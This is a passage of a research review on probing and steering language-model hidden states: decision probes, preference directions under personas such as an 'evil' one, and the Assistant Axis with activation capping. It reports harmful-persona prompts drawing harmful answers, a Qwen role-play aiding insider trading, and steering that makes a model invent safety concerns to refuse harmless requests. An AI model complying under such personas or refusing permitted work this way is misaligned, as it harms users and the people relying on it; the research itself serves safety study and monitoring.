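Some of the steered reasoning is coherent, which is evidence against a general breakdown. In one case, a model supported its new answer with the false claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. But such cases were not the most common kind. Of the 200 steered responses that Cox and colleagues rechecked, a language model had originally classified 108 as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. Only 47 had false premises that supported the conclusion, as in the Messi example.

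They also tried a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probe's AUC was above 0.9 only for anachronisms, and even for those, steering had almost no more effect than the random directions. But Esakkiraja and colleagues could accurately predict the same model's decisions about tools before it started to reason. Whether a probe can read a decision early evidently depends on the decision as well as the model.

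### How much of a split a high AUC leaves

Neither paper describes sampling more than one unsteered answer per question to train or test its probes. The "yes" and "no" runs therefore come from different questions, and the AUC measures how well a probe distinguishes questions that get a "yes" from those that get a "no". It doesn't show how often a model would change its answer if asked the same question again.

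A high AUC does limit how much splitting there can be. Suppose a fraction f of the questions split 70/30, half of them in favour of "yes" and half in favour of "no". The other questions have fixed answers, also half "yes" and half "no". A probe that reads the shares perfectly can go wrong only when it compares a "yes" run and a "no" run that both come from split questions. This happens with probability f², and the probe ranks 70 per cent of these pairs correctly, so

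AUC = (1 − f²) + 0.7f² = 1 − 0.3f².

With an AUC of 0.988, the lowest score for anachronisms, f is 0.2. At least four fifths of the questions would then have fixed answers, so a persona mixture would have little variation to explain. But a fifth of the questions could still split 70/30 without bringing a perfect probe below 0.988. With an AUC of 0.95, the fraction could be about 40 per cent, and with 0.90 it could be 58 per cent. A real probe makes other mistakes as well, so fewer questions could split at a given AUC. For each question that does split, the probe's within-prompt AUC is 0.5, because every sample starts from the same hidden state.

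A low AUC is harder to interpret. On logical deduction, 0.69 could mean that the model's answers to every question split 69/31 across repeated runs and the probe predicts those proportions perfectly. It could equally mean that the model always gives the same answer to a given question and the probe often misreads it. Running each question ten times would usually distinguish these extremes.

There are two hints about what such runs would show. Cox and colleagues tested a range of steering strengths that included zero, where any changed answer would come from resampling alone, but they don't discuss that result. When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered with an unrelated direction, no decisions changed. If the model's decisions on many of those requests had split 70/30 across repeated runs, some should have changed by chance, whatever direction the researchers added. The decisions were therefore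 probably close to fixed, unless the steered runs used no random sampling, which the paper doesn't specify.

A logistic probe's output is a poor substitute for running the model repeatedly on the same request. Esakkiraja and colleagues' probe gave one request a 0.9992 probability of a tool call and another a probability of less than one in a hundred million. The probe was trained on only one decision per request, and a classifier with thousands of weights can easily become overconfident. Its output would be a reliable estimate of how often the model calls the tool only if someone had checked it against repeated runs.

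### Could the question's text explain the result?

A probe may succeed by picking up simple features of the question. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked models to write conclusions from sets of premises and tried to predict which conclusions would be correct. On new kinds of problem, a baseline that used four features of the problem's difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every hidden-state probe at the position before the answer. The paper gives no scores for this result.

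The way researchers label answers can also create a false signal. When Villuri and colleagues counted a conclusion as correct if it contained the right keywords, their probes seemed to work well even on new kinds of problem. But features of the visible answer, such as its length and format, worked equally well. When two language models judged the answers instead, the share counted as strictly correct fell from 15.7 to 5.5 per cent. For one model, visible features then beat hidden states by 12 to 13 percentage points. The keyword labels depended partly on how an answer looked, so anything correlated with its appearance could predict them.

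The problem with labels hardly affects the two experiments on decisions, because it is usually clear whether a model called a tool or chose (A). Difficulty is also a less direct threat, because it makes a wrong answer more likely but doesn't determine whether the answer is "yes" or "no".

A probe could also score well by picking up other clues in the question. For example, an iPhone in a sentence about the Second World War is a strong clue to the answer. The two halves of the BFCL benchmark differ in whether any listed tool fits the request, so a probe could score well by detecting that. Neither Esakkiraja and colleagues nor Cox and colleagues report a text-only baseline, so it is unclear how much of their AUC could come from such clues.

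Gemma 2 2B was right about anachronisms only 77 per cent of the time, so a probe that detected anachronisms perfectly would predict the model's answers with an AUC of only about 0.77, if the errors were spread evenly. Cox and colleagues' probe reached 0.997, so its direction must also track the model's mistakes. But a predictor trained on the text could learn some of these mistakes too, for instance if the model tends to miss anachronisms in long sentences.

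Mendi and Bent (2026) used a text-only baseline for a comparable decision in *Why2Speak*. Qwen3-8B followed a conversation among several people and had to decide at a given moment whether to speak or stay silent. Before the model began to reason, a probe predicted its decision with an AUC of 0.664, while a predictor given only the text reached 0.631, a difference well within the reported uncertainty. After the reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.976, but Mendi and Bent warn that a probe at that point may recover information from what the model has just written.

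The results were very different for a version fine-tuned to decide at once, without reasoning. The probe reached an AUC of 0.997 before the answer, compared with 0.621 for the text-only baseline. The network computes its hidden states from the text alone, so a large gap means that it has computed something the baseline did not get from the text, in this case its own next token.

When a model decides in a single token, Villuri and colleagues suggest comparing the probe with the difference between the two answers' logits. In their main experiment, Qwen3-0.6B judged 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, and answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, compared with 0.887 for the logit difference, which requires no training. The logit for "yes" was always higher than the logit for "no", but the gap tended to be larger when the conclusion was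 valid. Moving the threshold on this gap raised the model's accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent.

This example also shows that what a model represents can differ from what it chooses. The probe detected very accurately whether a conclusion was valid, but the model chose "yes" every time, so validity could not explain any difference between its choices. A study of choices has to use the choices themselves as labels.

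When the model reasons first, the logits at the end of the prompt are for the first word of the reasoning, so the same comparison isn't possible. A reasonable substitute would be to make the model answer immediately and record the probability of "yes". If that probability predicted the answer after reasoning as well as the probe did, the probe would be convenient but would not reveal anything that the model's outputs don't.

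Tests on unfamiliar questions would help too. Villuri and colleagues tested their probe on problems whose logical structure was absent from training, so it couldn't rely on recognising the structure. Cox and colleagues tested each direction on new questions of the same kind, and Esakkiraja and colleagues likewise split the requests within each benchmark. A direction for "yes" that also worked on a different kind of question would be less likely to depend on one task's wording.

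Resampling a single question is the most complete control, because every feature of the question is the same across samples. But it can only test probes that read a position after the first sampled token, where Mendi and Bent's warning about reading the model's own text applies.

When Mendi and Bent tried to train the model further, they also ran each prompt eight times, at a temperature of 0.8, and rewarded the runs that did better than the others. On some prompts all eight runs made the same decision, sometimes the wrong one, so those prompts gave no training signal. A study of choice splits would have the same problem with such prompts.

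### Decision variables that are not personas

Even with every control in place, a direction for "yes" or for calling a tool would not be a persona direction. Both experiments change the question and keep the model and its instructions the same. If the same patient, helpful assistant answers all 500 questions about social behaviour, its character contributes equally to the "yes" and "no" runs and cancels out when the researchers subtract one mean from the other. The resulting direction reflects only the differences between the actions the assistant approves of and those it doesn't.

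The direction could reflect a persona if some questions evoked a strict judge and others a lenient one. As with the teacher, the direction should also predict the judge's other traits, such as a harsher tone, but neither study tests this.

Cox and colleagues conclude that their probes probably found general concepts, such as plausibility, which determine the answer when they apply to the question. This interpretation doesn't involve a persona. They converted the probes' directions into scores for the tokens in the vocabulary, using the step that normally produces the logits. Many of the top tokens were meaningless, but they included "impossible" for the anachronism direction in several models, and "unacceptable" and "inappropriate" for the social judgement direction. The probes that Gilg and colleagues trained on preferences may not show a persona either, since a direction can represent how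 attractive a task is without representing who finds it attractive.

Assefa and Cho (2026) give an even clearer example of a decision variable that isn't a persona in *Hidden Commitment*. They gave a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, questions that each came with two contradictory documents. One document might say that Ireland became independent in 1922, and the other that it did in 1985. The model often gave one of the two answers without mentioning the conflict.

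They subtracted the mean hidden state of the runs that followed one document from the mean of those that followed the other. The difference gave a direction that separated the two groups on new questions with an AUC of 0.994. Swapping the order of the documents hardly changed the result, so the direction didn't simply reflect whether the model had used the first or second document. In another small model, Gemma 3 1B, a direction built the same way reached 0.980.

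These high scores come from the tokens in which the model was giving its answer. The signal in the Qwen model was much weaker at the end of the prompt. A hidden state taken while the model writes "1985" could merely reflect the date it is writing, but steering provides some evidence that it reflects more than that. Assefa and Cho used 100 questions, each with the documents in both orders. Without steering, the model followed the document that the benchmark originally numbered second in 51.5 per cent of the runs. Steering in one direction raised this to 74.7 per cent of the runs with a clear answer, and steering in the other lowered it to 32.2 per cent. Steering in a random direction left it between 51.0 and 52.3 per cent. The effect was much smaller in Gemma, where steering changed 28 answers out of 960 and a random direction changed 2.

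Assefa and Cho ran the model at a temperature of zero, so each prompt had a single answer. The figure of 51.5 per cent therefore describes a nearly equal split between the two documents across different prompts, not an almost even split on any one prompt.

The direction tracks which document the answer comes from. A model would need some such variable to answer from one document rather than the other, whatever its character. Nothing in the experiment connects the direction with the traits of a persona, such as a trusting one that believes whatever it reads last or a sceptical one that prefers the more plausible date.

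Candour, meaning whether the model tells the user about the conflict, is closer to a character trait. Assefa and Cho found a separate direction for it in a later layer, readable just before the response began. This direction was less accurate, with an AUC of 0.767 for any mention of the conflict and 0.855 for responses that mentioned it and refused to take a side. Steering along it made the model mention the conflict in up to 29 of 109 cases where it had ignored an instruction to point out disagreements. Adding a second direction, which steered the model away from settling on one answer, raised the number to 46. This is still evidence about a single behaviour, because Assefa and Cho didn't test whether a model steered towards candour also becomes more open about other things, as a more candid persona would.

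## Probes that read preferences under different personas

The studies of tool calls and yes/no questions varied the request but kept the same persona. Gilg and colleagues varied the persona too, measuring a model's preferences as the default assistant and under several other personas. They tested whether one direction in the hidden states tracks all of these preferences.

### From inconsistent choices to one scale

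Their way of measuring preferences comes from *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). The team gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and told them to reply with only "A" or "B". The team presented every pair in both orders and, in most experiments, sampled each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.

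When a model picks x in some samples and y in others, Mazeika and colleagues treat the inconsistency as noise around a single scale. In their model, the utility of an outcome varies from one comparison to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment, so

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

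where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Maximum likelihood gives the μ and σ that make the observed choices most probable. A 70/30 split, for instance, corresponds to a gap between the means of about 0.52 times the square root in the denominator.

For a single pair, this equation fits two personas who disagree just as well as one persona who wavers. With three or more options, the two accounts can lead to different predictions. Suppose a teacher ranks a proof above a quiz and a quiz above an advertisement, a copywriter ranks them the other way round, and 70 per cent of samples express the teacher. Every pair then splits 70/30. If one persona instead wavers on a single scale with equal variances, the gaps between neighbouring options add up, so two 70/30 splits imply that it chooses the proof over the advertisement more than 70 per cent of the time.

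| Pair | Teacher in 70% of samples, copywriter in 30% | Single scale, equal variances |
|---|---|---|
| Proof over quiz | 70% | 70% |
| Quiz over advertisement | 70% | 70% |
| Proof over advertisement | 70% | 85% |

The best fit of the single scale to the teacher and copywriter's choices would give about 64, 64 and 76 per cent. The errors are large, but the scale still predicts the right favourite in every pair. Mazeika and colleagues measured fit by that standard, converting each split into a winner before computing accuracy, so high accuracy on their test is compatible with a persona mixture. Comparing the exact percentages would not settle the matter either, because giving each outcome its own variance can reduce the errors.

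Their data limit how much splitting there can be. A cycle occurs when a model picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. If all three pairs split as in the table, separate samples would form a cycle 15 to 21 per cent of the time, on either account. In the largest models the rate was below 1 per cent, so triples that split this evenly must be rare. Choices between two options of similar value could still split often without producing cycles, as long as the model clearly ranks both above or both below the third.

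Some 50/50 preferences in such data come from a model that answers each prompt the same way every time. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked "A" whichever option came first. When the sum was $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and when it was $1,000 it took the car. Averaging over the two orders turns the $3,000 result into a 50/50 preference. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always picking "A" is how the model expresses indifference, and they found that the averaging made the utilities predict new choices better.

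A fitted scale is also specific to the prompt the model is given. When the same team had a Llama model simulate American politicians, the utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those of Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13.

### Training the preference probe

Gilg and colleagues drew their 6,000 tasks from five collections: real requests to ChatGPT, general instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and requests that put a model's values in conflict. An earlier report on the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, gives the prompt, which told the model to begin with "Task A:" or "Task B:" and then complete that task. In this earlier version, each task took part in about 15 comparisons, and utilities from three repeat runs correlated with the originals at 0.94.

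The utilities come from pairs, but the probe works on one task at a time. The researchers gave the model each task alone and recorded a hidden state x at the end of the prompt. For Gemma-3-27B, this was the token that closes the user's message, and for Qwen-3.5-122B it was the last token before the reply. They then used ridge regression, which chooses the weights w and constant b that minimise

Σ_i (μ_i − w·x_i − b)² + α‖w‖².

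The first term is the error in predicting the utilities, and the second penalises large weights. The penalty helps prevent overfitting, which is a risk because Gemma's hidden state has more numbers (5,376) than the training set has tasks (4,000). The researchers used 1,000 further tasks to choose α and tested the probe on the last 1,000, with utilities from a separate run of choices.

On these held-out tasks, the predicted and measured utilities correlated at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen, so the probe accounted for about 75 and 89 per cent of the variance. When the researchers left a whole topic out of training and tested on it, the correlations were 0.834 and 0.872. A probe trained on the output of a separate text encoder did worse on both tests, and the gap was wider on unfamiliar topics, so the preference probe evidently picks up more than the subject of a task.

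The probe also tracked changes in preference. After a prompt such as "you adore cheese", the change in the probe's scores for tasks about cheese correlated at about 0.95 with the change in how often the model chose them. In a harder test, the researchers wrote pairs of ten-sentence biographies that differed only in whether one sentence described a liking or a dislike for some subject. Out of 50 tasks, the one on that subject had the largest difference in probe score between the two versions in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

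### The same tasks under an evil persona

The most striking change came with a persona named Damien Kross, whose prompt describes a man who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests and paired each with a harmless one on the same topic. They wrote an answer fulfilling each request, inserted it as if the model had produced it, and applied the probe at its end. The table shows Gemma's average probe score for harmful conversations minus its average for harmless ones.

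| Predictor | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Preference probe | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The text encoder also received the persona prompt, and its gap narrowed, but only the preference probe's gap changed sign. Another persona, Aura, who claims to have inner experiences, reduced the gap without reversing it, so adding a persona prompt does not always reverse the scores.

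The reversal occurred clearly only on Gemma, and only at the end of the inserted answer. At the end of the user's message, and at both positions on Qwen, the gap shrank towards zero but stayed negative. The text encoder's scores for true and false statements did switch places when a prompt told the model to lie.

### Predicting one persona's preferences with another's probe

Evil was one of six personas that the researchers compared with the default assistant. The others were a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker and Aura. The researchers chose the six from a larger set so that their preferences would differ, then fitted a separate utility scale for each on Gemma.

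Gilg and colleagues applied a probe trained on the assistant's preferences to hidden states computed under an evil persona's prompt. The probe's predictions correlated with the evil persona's utilities at +0.243. If the probe had learned only what the assistant likes, it would have predicted them only as well as the assistant's own utilities do, and those correlate with the evil persona's at −0.146. In all 42 combinations of a training persona and a different test persona, the probe predicted the test persona's utilities better than the training persona's utilities did.

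A correlation of 0.243 accounts for only 6 per cent of the variance, and the probes remain biased towards the personas they were trained on. Across the 30 combinations without the assistant, the probes' predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the tested persona's preferences and 0.67 with the training persona's. Increasing the number of training personas from one to four, with the number of training tasks fixed at 2,000, raised the average correlation on a new persona from 0.49 to 0.71.

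The result for the evil persona may also be fragile. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* earlier tested a persona with the same name and a very similar description, and found a correlation of −0.16. That test used a neighbouring layer, a token position about two away, and different tasks, but none of these differences would obviously reverse the sign.

The researchers also looked for a common character behind all the personas. If the assistant were that character, a probe's errors should lean towards the assistant's preferences more than towards any other persona's. After the researchers removed the influence of the training and test personas, the predictions leaned about as much towards Aura and the strategist as towards the assistant, and slightly more towards the mathematician. They therefore found no evidence of a single agent behind the different personas.

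### Steering choices with the preference direction

To test whether the direction influences choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to the hidden states over one task's tokens in the prompt and subtracted it over the other's. They tested 150 pairs of tasks, each in both orders. When they intervened at layer 23 of Gemma at the greatest strength, the model chose the first of these tasks about 99 per cent of the time, and about 1 per cent of the time when they reversed the signs. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The assistant's direction also influenced choices under the six other personas, where the share choosing that task moved from about 5 to 95 per cent on average.

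The shift in the earlier report was only about 17 percentage points, on pairs where the model's choices were already inconsistent. That report used a direction from layer 31, but steering worked best between layers 17 and 26 in the later experiments, so the choice of layer may explain much of the difference.

The direction can control choices, but the model doesn't need it to make them. When the researchers removed it from the hidden states, the model's usual choice stayed the same in 98 to 99 per cent of pairs. Removing a random direction changed more choices. Other directions evidently carry enough information for the model to choose without this one.

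Steering hardly changed Qwen's choices, even though the probe predicted utilities better on Qwen than on Gemma. The largest swing in a pilot on ten pairs was 6 percentage points at the standard strengths, compared with 94 on Gemma. Raising the strength up to 40-fold gave swings of only 5 to 17 points.

### Preference or obedience to the prompt?

A persona prompt is also an instruction. When the probe's scores favour sabotage under the evil persona, its direction could represent either a liking for sabotage or the fact that sabotage fits the instruction. If it represents the latter, the probe would be measuring obedience, and its scores would change between personas only because the instructions differ.

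The best of Gilg and colleagues' several replies uses steering. They gave the model, under the evil persona, a choice between a harmful and a harmless task, and added the direction to the harmless one. The model chose the harmless task, against its persona. If the direction represented general obedience to the persona prompt, adding it anywhere should have pushed the model towards the harmful task. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, but not a narrower version in which the direction marks a particular task as the one to do, since strengthening that mark on the harmless task would produce the same result. The researchers accept that their evidence does not exclude every explanation based on instructions or on how prominent a task is in the context.

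Another test put the persona prompt in an earlier message than the task choice. Steering then moved choices between 10 and 90 per cent, compared with 6 and 94 per cent when both were in the same message. But the prompt was still in context for the model to obey, so this test adds little.

Prompts with conflicting preferences are more informative. A prompt that describes a love of mathematics and a hatred of cheese doesn't determine whether the model should choose a mathematics problem about cheese. On these tasks, changes in the probe's score correlated with changes in the model's choices at 0.86 to 0.88. The probe was tracking how the model resolved the conflict, but a model that weighed two instructions against each other would also have to resolve it.

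The objection is weakest where there is no persona prompt. The researchers trained the original probe without one. They present this as an argument rather than evidence, since obedience could still have correlated with the assistant's preferences. They also steered the default assistant on open-ended requests, and the effects don't look like changes in obedience. Strong negative steering made it invent safety concerns to refuse harmless requests, and strong positive steering made it turn down work as beneath it.

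Finally, they tested eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had fine-tuned to have different characters. With the best layer chosen for each version, a probe trained on the ordinary model predicted all eleven sets of preferences better than the ordinary model's own utilities did. For a malicious character, the correlation was 0.25 for the probe and −0.14 for the utilities. These tests used no persona prompt, so obedience to one can't explain the results.

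Another fine-tuned character gave the opposite result. The researchers trained Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist and also used a sadistic persona prompt when testing it. The assistant probe's predictions had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist probe's predictions had a correlation of +0.05 with the assistant's. The researchers typically found correlations of 0.4 to 0.7 between prompted personas, but those were in Gemma, so the failure could be due to fine-tuning, this particular character, or the model. Most of the evidence for a shared direction therefore comes from prompted personas.

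### What the probe could reveal about a 70/30 split

Suppose the researcher with the geometry proof and the mattress advertisement uses this probe. She gives the model each task alone, computes the two scores, and converts their difference into a probability of choosing the proof. If the probe is perfect, that probability is 70 per cent. But like any probe on the prompt, it gives the same figure for all 100 samples. It couldn't have learned to distinguish between samples, because it was trained to predict utilities that average over many choices, which removes the differences between samples.

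*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports that its probe picked the model's preferred task in 77 per cent of pairs. The model may have chosen inconsistently in some of the remaining 23 per cent. If it picks one task in a pair 70 per cent of the time, no predictor that works from the prompt can be right about more than 70 per cent of samples for that pair.

Reading the hidden states for a prompt that contains both tasks wouldn't solve the problem. Gilg and colleagues ran the same two tasks in opposite orders and copied the hidden states at the end of the user's message from one prompt into the other. Copying all layers reversed Gemma's choice in 57 per cent of 9,611 cases. In a smaller follow-up, the reversal rate was 84 per cent, but it fell to 31 per cent when the receiving prompt contained two unrelated tasks. So before the model writes anything, these states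 carry information about which task it favours and that task's position. If the model is undecided and would choose one task 70 per cent of the time, copying the states can transfer only that probability, not the outcome of a particular draw.

Because the model begins its reply with "Task A:" or "Task B:", it also samples almost no text before choosing in which different runs could take on different characters.

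The discovery that personas share a direction doesn't help to decide between the accounts. Write s(A, z) for the score of task A under persona z. With a graded preference, there is one persona, and

P(A) = Φ(s(A, z) − s(B, z)).

In the mixture formula, the same expression takes the place of P(A | c, z):

P(A) = Σ_z P(z | c) · Φ(s(A, z) − s(B, z)).

A single persona with a difference of 0.52 chooses the proof 70 per cent of the time, as does a mixture of 71 per cent teachers with a difference of +2 and 29 per cent copywriters with a difference of −2. In both equations, the reading along a single preference direction depends on the persona. Gilg and colleagues found evidence for that dependence by specifying the persona in the prompt. The accounts differ on the weights P(z | c) when the prompt leaves the persona open, and the experiments did not measure those weights.

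One of their results does look like a possible mixture. In one example, Gemma with the evil prompt and no steering answered a question about what makes a meaningful life by saying that it was a harmless AI assistant and wouldn't play a sadist. With positive steering, it praised betrayal and screams. On questions of this kind, a second model rated the unsteered answers under the evil prompt at 3.14 for evilness on average, compared with about 1 for the default assistant. The average could be 3.14 because roughly half the answers were refusals in the assistant's voice and the rest were thoroughly evil, or because every answer was moderately evil. Scores for repeated samples of one question would distinguish these cases.

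### Emotion and agreement as alternatives

Two runs could also differ in a way that affects the choice without changing who is speaking. Emotion might be one such difference. In *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic identified 171 directions for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Gilg and colleagues, Sofroniew's team found them by having the model write stories about each emotion and taking differences between the average hidden states.

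*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) summarises findings that the model represents the present speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's, and that the main axes of variation roughly correspond to how pleasant and how intense an emotion is. Steering along the emotion directions changed the model's preferences and how often it misbehaved.

This suggests an alternative to the persona mixture, a single persona whose mood varies between answers. The patient teacher might start one answer cheerfully and another wearily, and choose the proof only when cheerful. A probe reading the hidden state after the opening sentence could then predict the choice, even though the same teacher wrote both answers. To show that the runs express different personas, the researcher would need to find differences that a change of mood doesn't explain, such as different beliefs or long-term goals.

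Researchers dispute how much the emotion directions represent. *Emotion Concepts* argues that they encode concepts rather than words, partly because the story writer was forbidden to name the emotion. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tried a similar test with averaged word vectors, which have no access to word order or context, and found that these could also identify the emotion. Removing every text with an emotion word or a synonym lowered their score by only about one point. For example, the vocabulary of a story about a man who has lost his job and his wife and faces arrest is enough to show that he is desperate. This criticism applies to reading emotions from hidden states, not to the steering results. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) accepts that the representations change Claude's output, but finds that they don't reorganise attention, decision speed and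 motivation as emotions do in animals.

Agreement is another candidate. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked Qwen2.5-14B to support or oppose statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They recorded the hidden state at the last token before the answer and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. At layer 28, the first component accounted for 26.3 per cent of the variance and correlated at 0.892 with the model's choice. No other component correlated with the choice above 0.3.

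The same axis tracked more than political opinions. When the model judged whether one letter comes before another in the alphabet, projections on this axis correlated at 0.995 with projections on an axis derived from that task. Steering along the first axis changed choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect" but not between "apple" and "banana". Lu and colleagues conclude that a single direction represents both what is good and what is true. Steering also changed the model's reasoning. When pushed to agree that "ice" comes before "house" alphabetically, it argued that "i" comes before "h".

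These results are another reason to be cautious about calling Gilg and colleagues' direction a preference. Their probe, trained only on choices between tasks, also separated true statements from false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. It may partly measure a general readiness to say yes. Such a direction could shift choices under any persona, but Lu and colleagues did not vary the persona. The correlation of 0.892 that Lu and colleagues report compares different statements, so it is no more informative about repeated samples of one statement than the correlations for tasks are.

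Gilg and colleagues suggest that steering might have failed on Qwen-3.5-122B because of its size or because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Lu and colleagues successfully steered eight models that are not mixture-of-experts models, including a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Size alone is therefore a less likely explanation, although Lu and colleagues derived their steering direction differently and added it at every position rather than only over the tasks.

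### When a role changes what a direction means

A probe's score could change because a persona values a task differently, or because the direction itself has come to mean something else. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this problem on Gemma 3 27B, the same model that Gilg and colleagues steered. They trained a classifier to separate true from false answers to simple yes/no questions, using the hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No". For each question, they then subtracted the classifier's score φ for the false answer from its score for the true one, and added up the results:

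margin = Σ_i [φ(q_i, true answer) − φ(q_i, false answer)].

A negative margin means the direction labels the answers backwards. This happened after a user declared it "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers. The classifier had apparently learned which answer was appropriate rather than which was true. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data so that the new direction would identify true answers in both settings.

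Even this direction reversed in longer conversations. After a conversation in which a model claimed to be conscious, the direction gave higher scores to false answers than to true ones on questions such as whether the model has subjective experiences, but it still worked on general science. The model's own answers changed in a similar way, with accuracy falling from 86 to 36 per cent on questions about its consciousness but only from 99 to 95 per cent on general facts.

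When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. A science fiction story on the same subject changed the margin much less. Lampinen and colleagues take this as evidence that the representations reflect the role the model is playing rather than a lasting change in what it believes.

A reversed score doesn't by itself show that the evil persona likes harmful tasks. The steering results suggest that it does, because adding the direction made the model choose the boosted task under every persona. If the direction had reversed its meaning under the evil prompt, steering should have had the opposite effect there. Such reversals can happen with other directions, as in some of Lampinen and colleagues' conversations, where the same steering changed answers in opposite ways at different points.

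The same problem would arise with repeated samples. Suppose the model writes a paragraph before choosing, and in some runs it adopts a sarcastic role that reverses the probe's scores. The probe could rank those runs backwards, and its AUC might fall to 0.5 even though the hidden states contained the answer. A new probe trained on the sampled runs might correct for this by learning to detect the role. But Lampinen and colleagues obtained the same reversals by replaying scripts the model had not written, so the conversation's text was enough to produce the role. A predictor that reads the sarcastic paragraph might detect the role just as well as the new probe.

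## Measuring and steering persona directions in choice tasks

Gilg and colleagues built their direction from choices and then checked whether it worked under different personas. Researchers can also build a direction from personas and then examine how it relates to choices. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* presents such directions as a way to monitor and control changes in a model's personality. Monitoring and control need separate evidence, because a direction can track a trait closely and still have little effect on behaviour.

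### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the direction that separates a model's default assistant from the other characters it can play. They worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They drew up a list of 275 roles, including a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and five sets of instructions for playing each one. Every set went with the same 240 questions, so each role produced 1,200 responses. A separate language model judged whether a response played the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers dropped the responses that did not play it, and averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of the rest. They did the same for the model's ordinary answers to the same questions. The axis is the difference:

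v = mean(default assistant) − mean(fully played roles).

The first principal component of the role averages, which is computed without the assistant, is related but not identical to the axis. Their cosine similarity is above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model, where 1 would mean the same direction. The component has evaluators and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and hermits at the other, and the order of the roles is very similar in all three models. The default assistant is almost at one end of this component but well inside the range on the next nine. The main difference among these characters therefore seems to be roughly how much they resemble the assistant.

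The components of this "persona space" account for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in hidden states across ordinary chat responses. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues think the rest probably reflects content and syntax. Two samples from one prompt may therefore differ much more in content than in apparent persona.

### How position on the axis changes

The researchers next had other language models play users in 100 conversations on each of four kinds of subject, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The target models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation, Qwen began by hedging about whether it was conscious and ended by calling the user, whose relatives were worried, a pioneer of a new kind of mind.

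Most of this movement follows the user's messages. A regression on the text of the latest user message alone explained more than half of the variation in where the next response would fall on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but little of the variation in how far the response would move from the previous one (R² of 0.10). Randomness in sampling and earlier turns of the conversation may each explain some of the remaining variation in position.

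Position on the axis also predicts later behaviour to some extent. The researchers paired the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns, then followed each with 440 harmful requests. The position of the first response correlated with the share of harmful answers on the second turn at 0.39 to 0.52, explaining 15 to 27 per cent of the variance. Openings near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. Further away, the share of harmful answers depended on the role. For example, the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

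These results all show prediction between prompts. The instruction to play a demon is still in the conversation when the harmful request arrives, so it can cause both the low position and the harmful answer. To test prediction within a prompt, the researchers would have to sample many responses to the same opening and check whether those further from the assistant persona led to more harmful answers.

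In one case study by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, replies sampled from the same point in a conversation differed in whether they refused. A user told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and Qwen complied with several unethical requests. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, and the projections of Qwen's responses returned to the assistant's usual range. When the user next asked about obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the sampled replies. The broker may have written one half and the assistant the other, or a single undecided character may have written both. The projections as computed can't distinguish these possibilities because they average over the response, including any refusal, so a difference between them could reflect the refusal itself.

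### Holding the model near the assistant

To test whether the axis influences behaviour, the researchers introduced *activation capping*, which changes a hidden state only if it has moved too far from the assistant:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

The vector v has length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed along it. If τ is 2, the formula leaves a hidden state that projects to 5 unchanged, but adds 3v to one that projects to −1, which raises its projection to 2. The researchers set τ near the default assistant's average position and applied the cap at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

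They tested the cap on prompts that give the model a harmful persona and then ask it for something harmful. Without the cap, these prompts drew harmful responses 65 to 89 per cent of the time across the three original models. They tried the cap on Qwen and Llama, where it cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent. Scores on four tests of ability, including mathematics and emotional intelligence, did not fall overall.

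The axis can therefore influence harmful behaviour, but how it does so is less clear. When the researchers replayed the broker conversation with the cap applied, Qwen still answered as a broker, one who suggested legal alternatives or declined. If capping worked by giving more weight to a separate assistant persona, the broker should have disappeared more often. The cap seems instead to have changed one character's conduct, although this is a single conversation and the assistant may just have been willing to use the broker's name.

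### An audit of 53 traits

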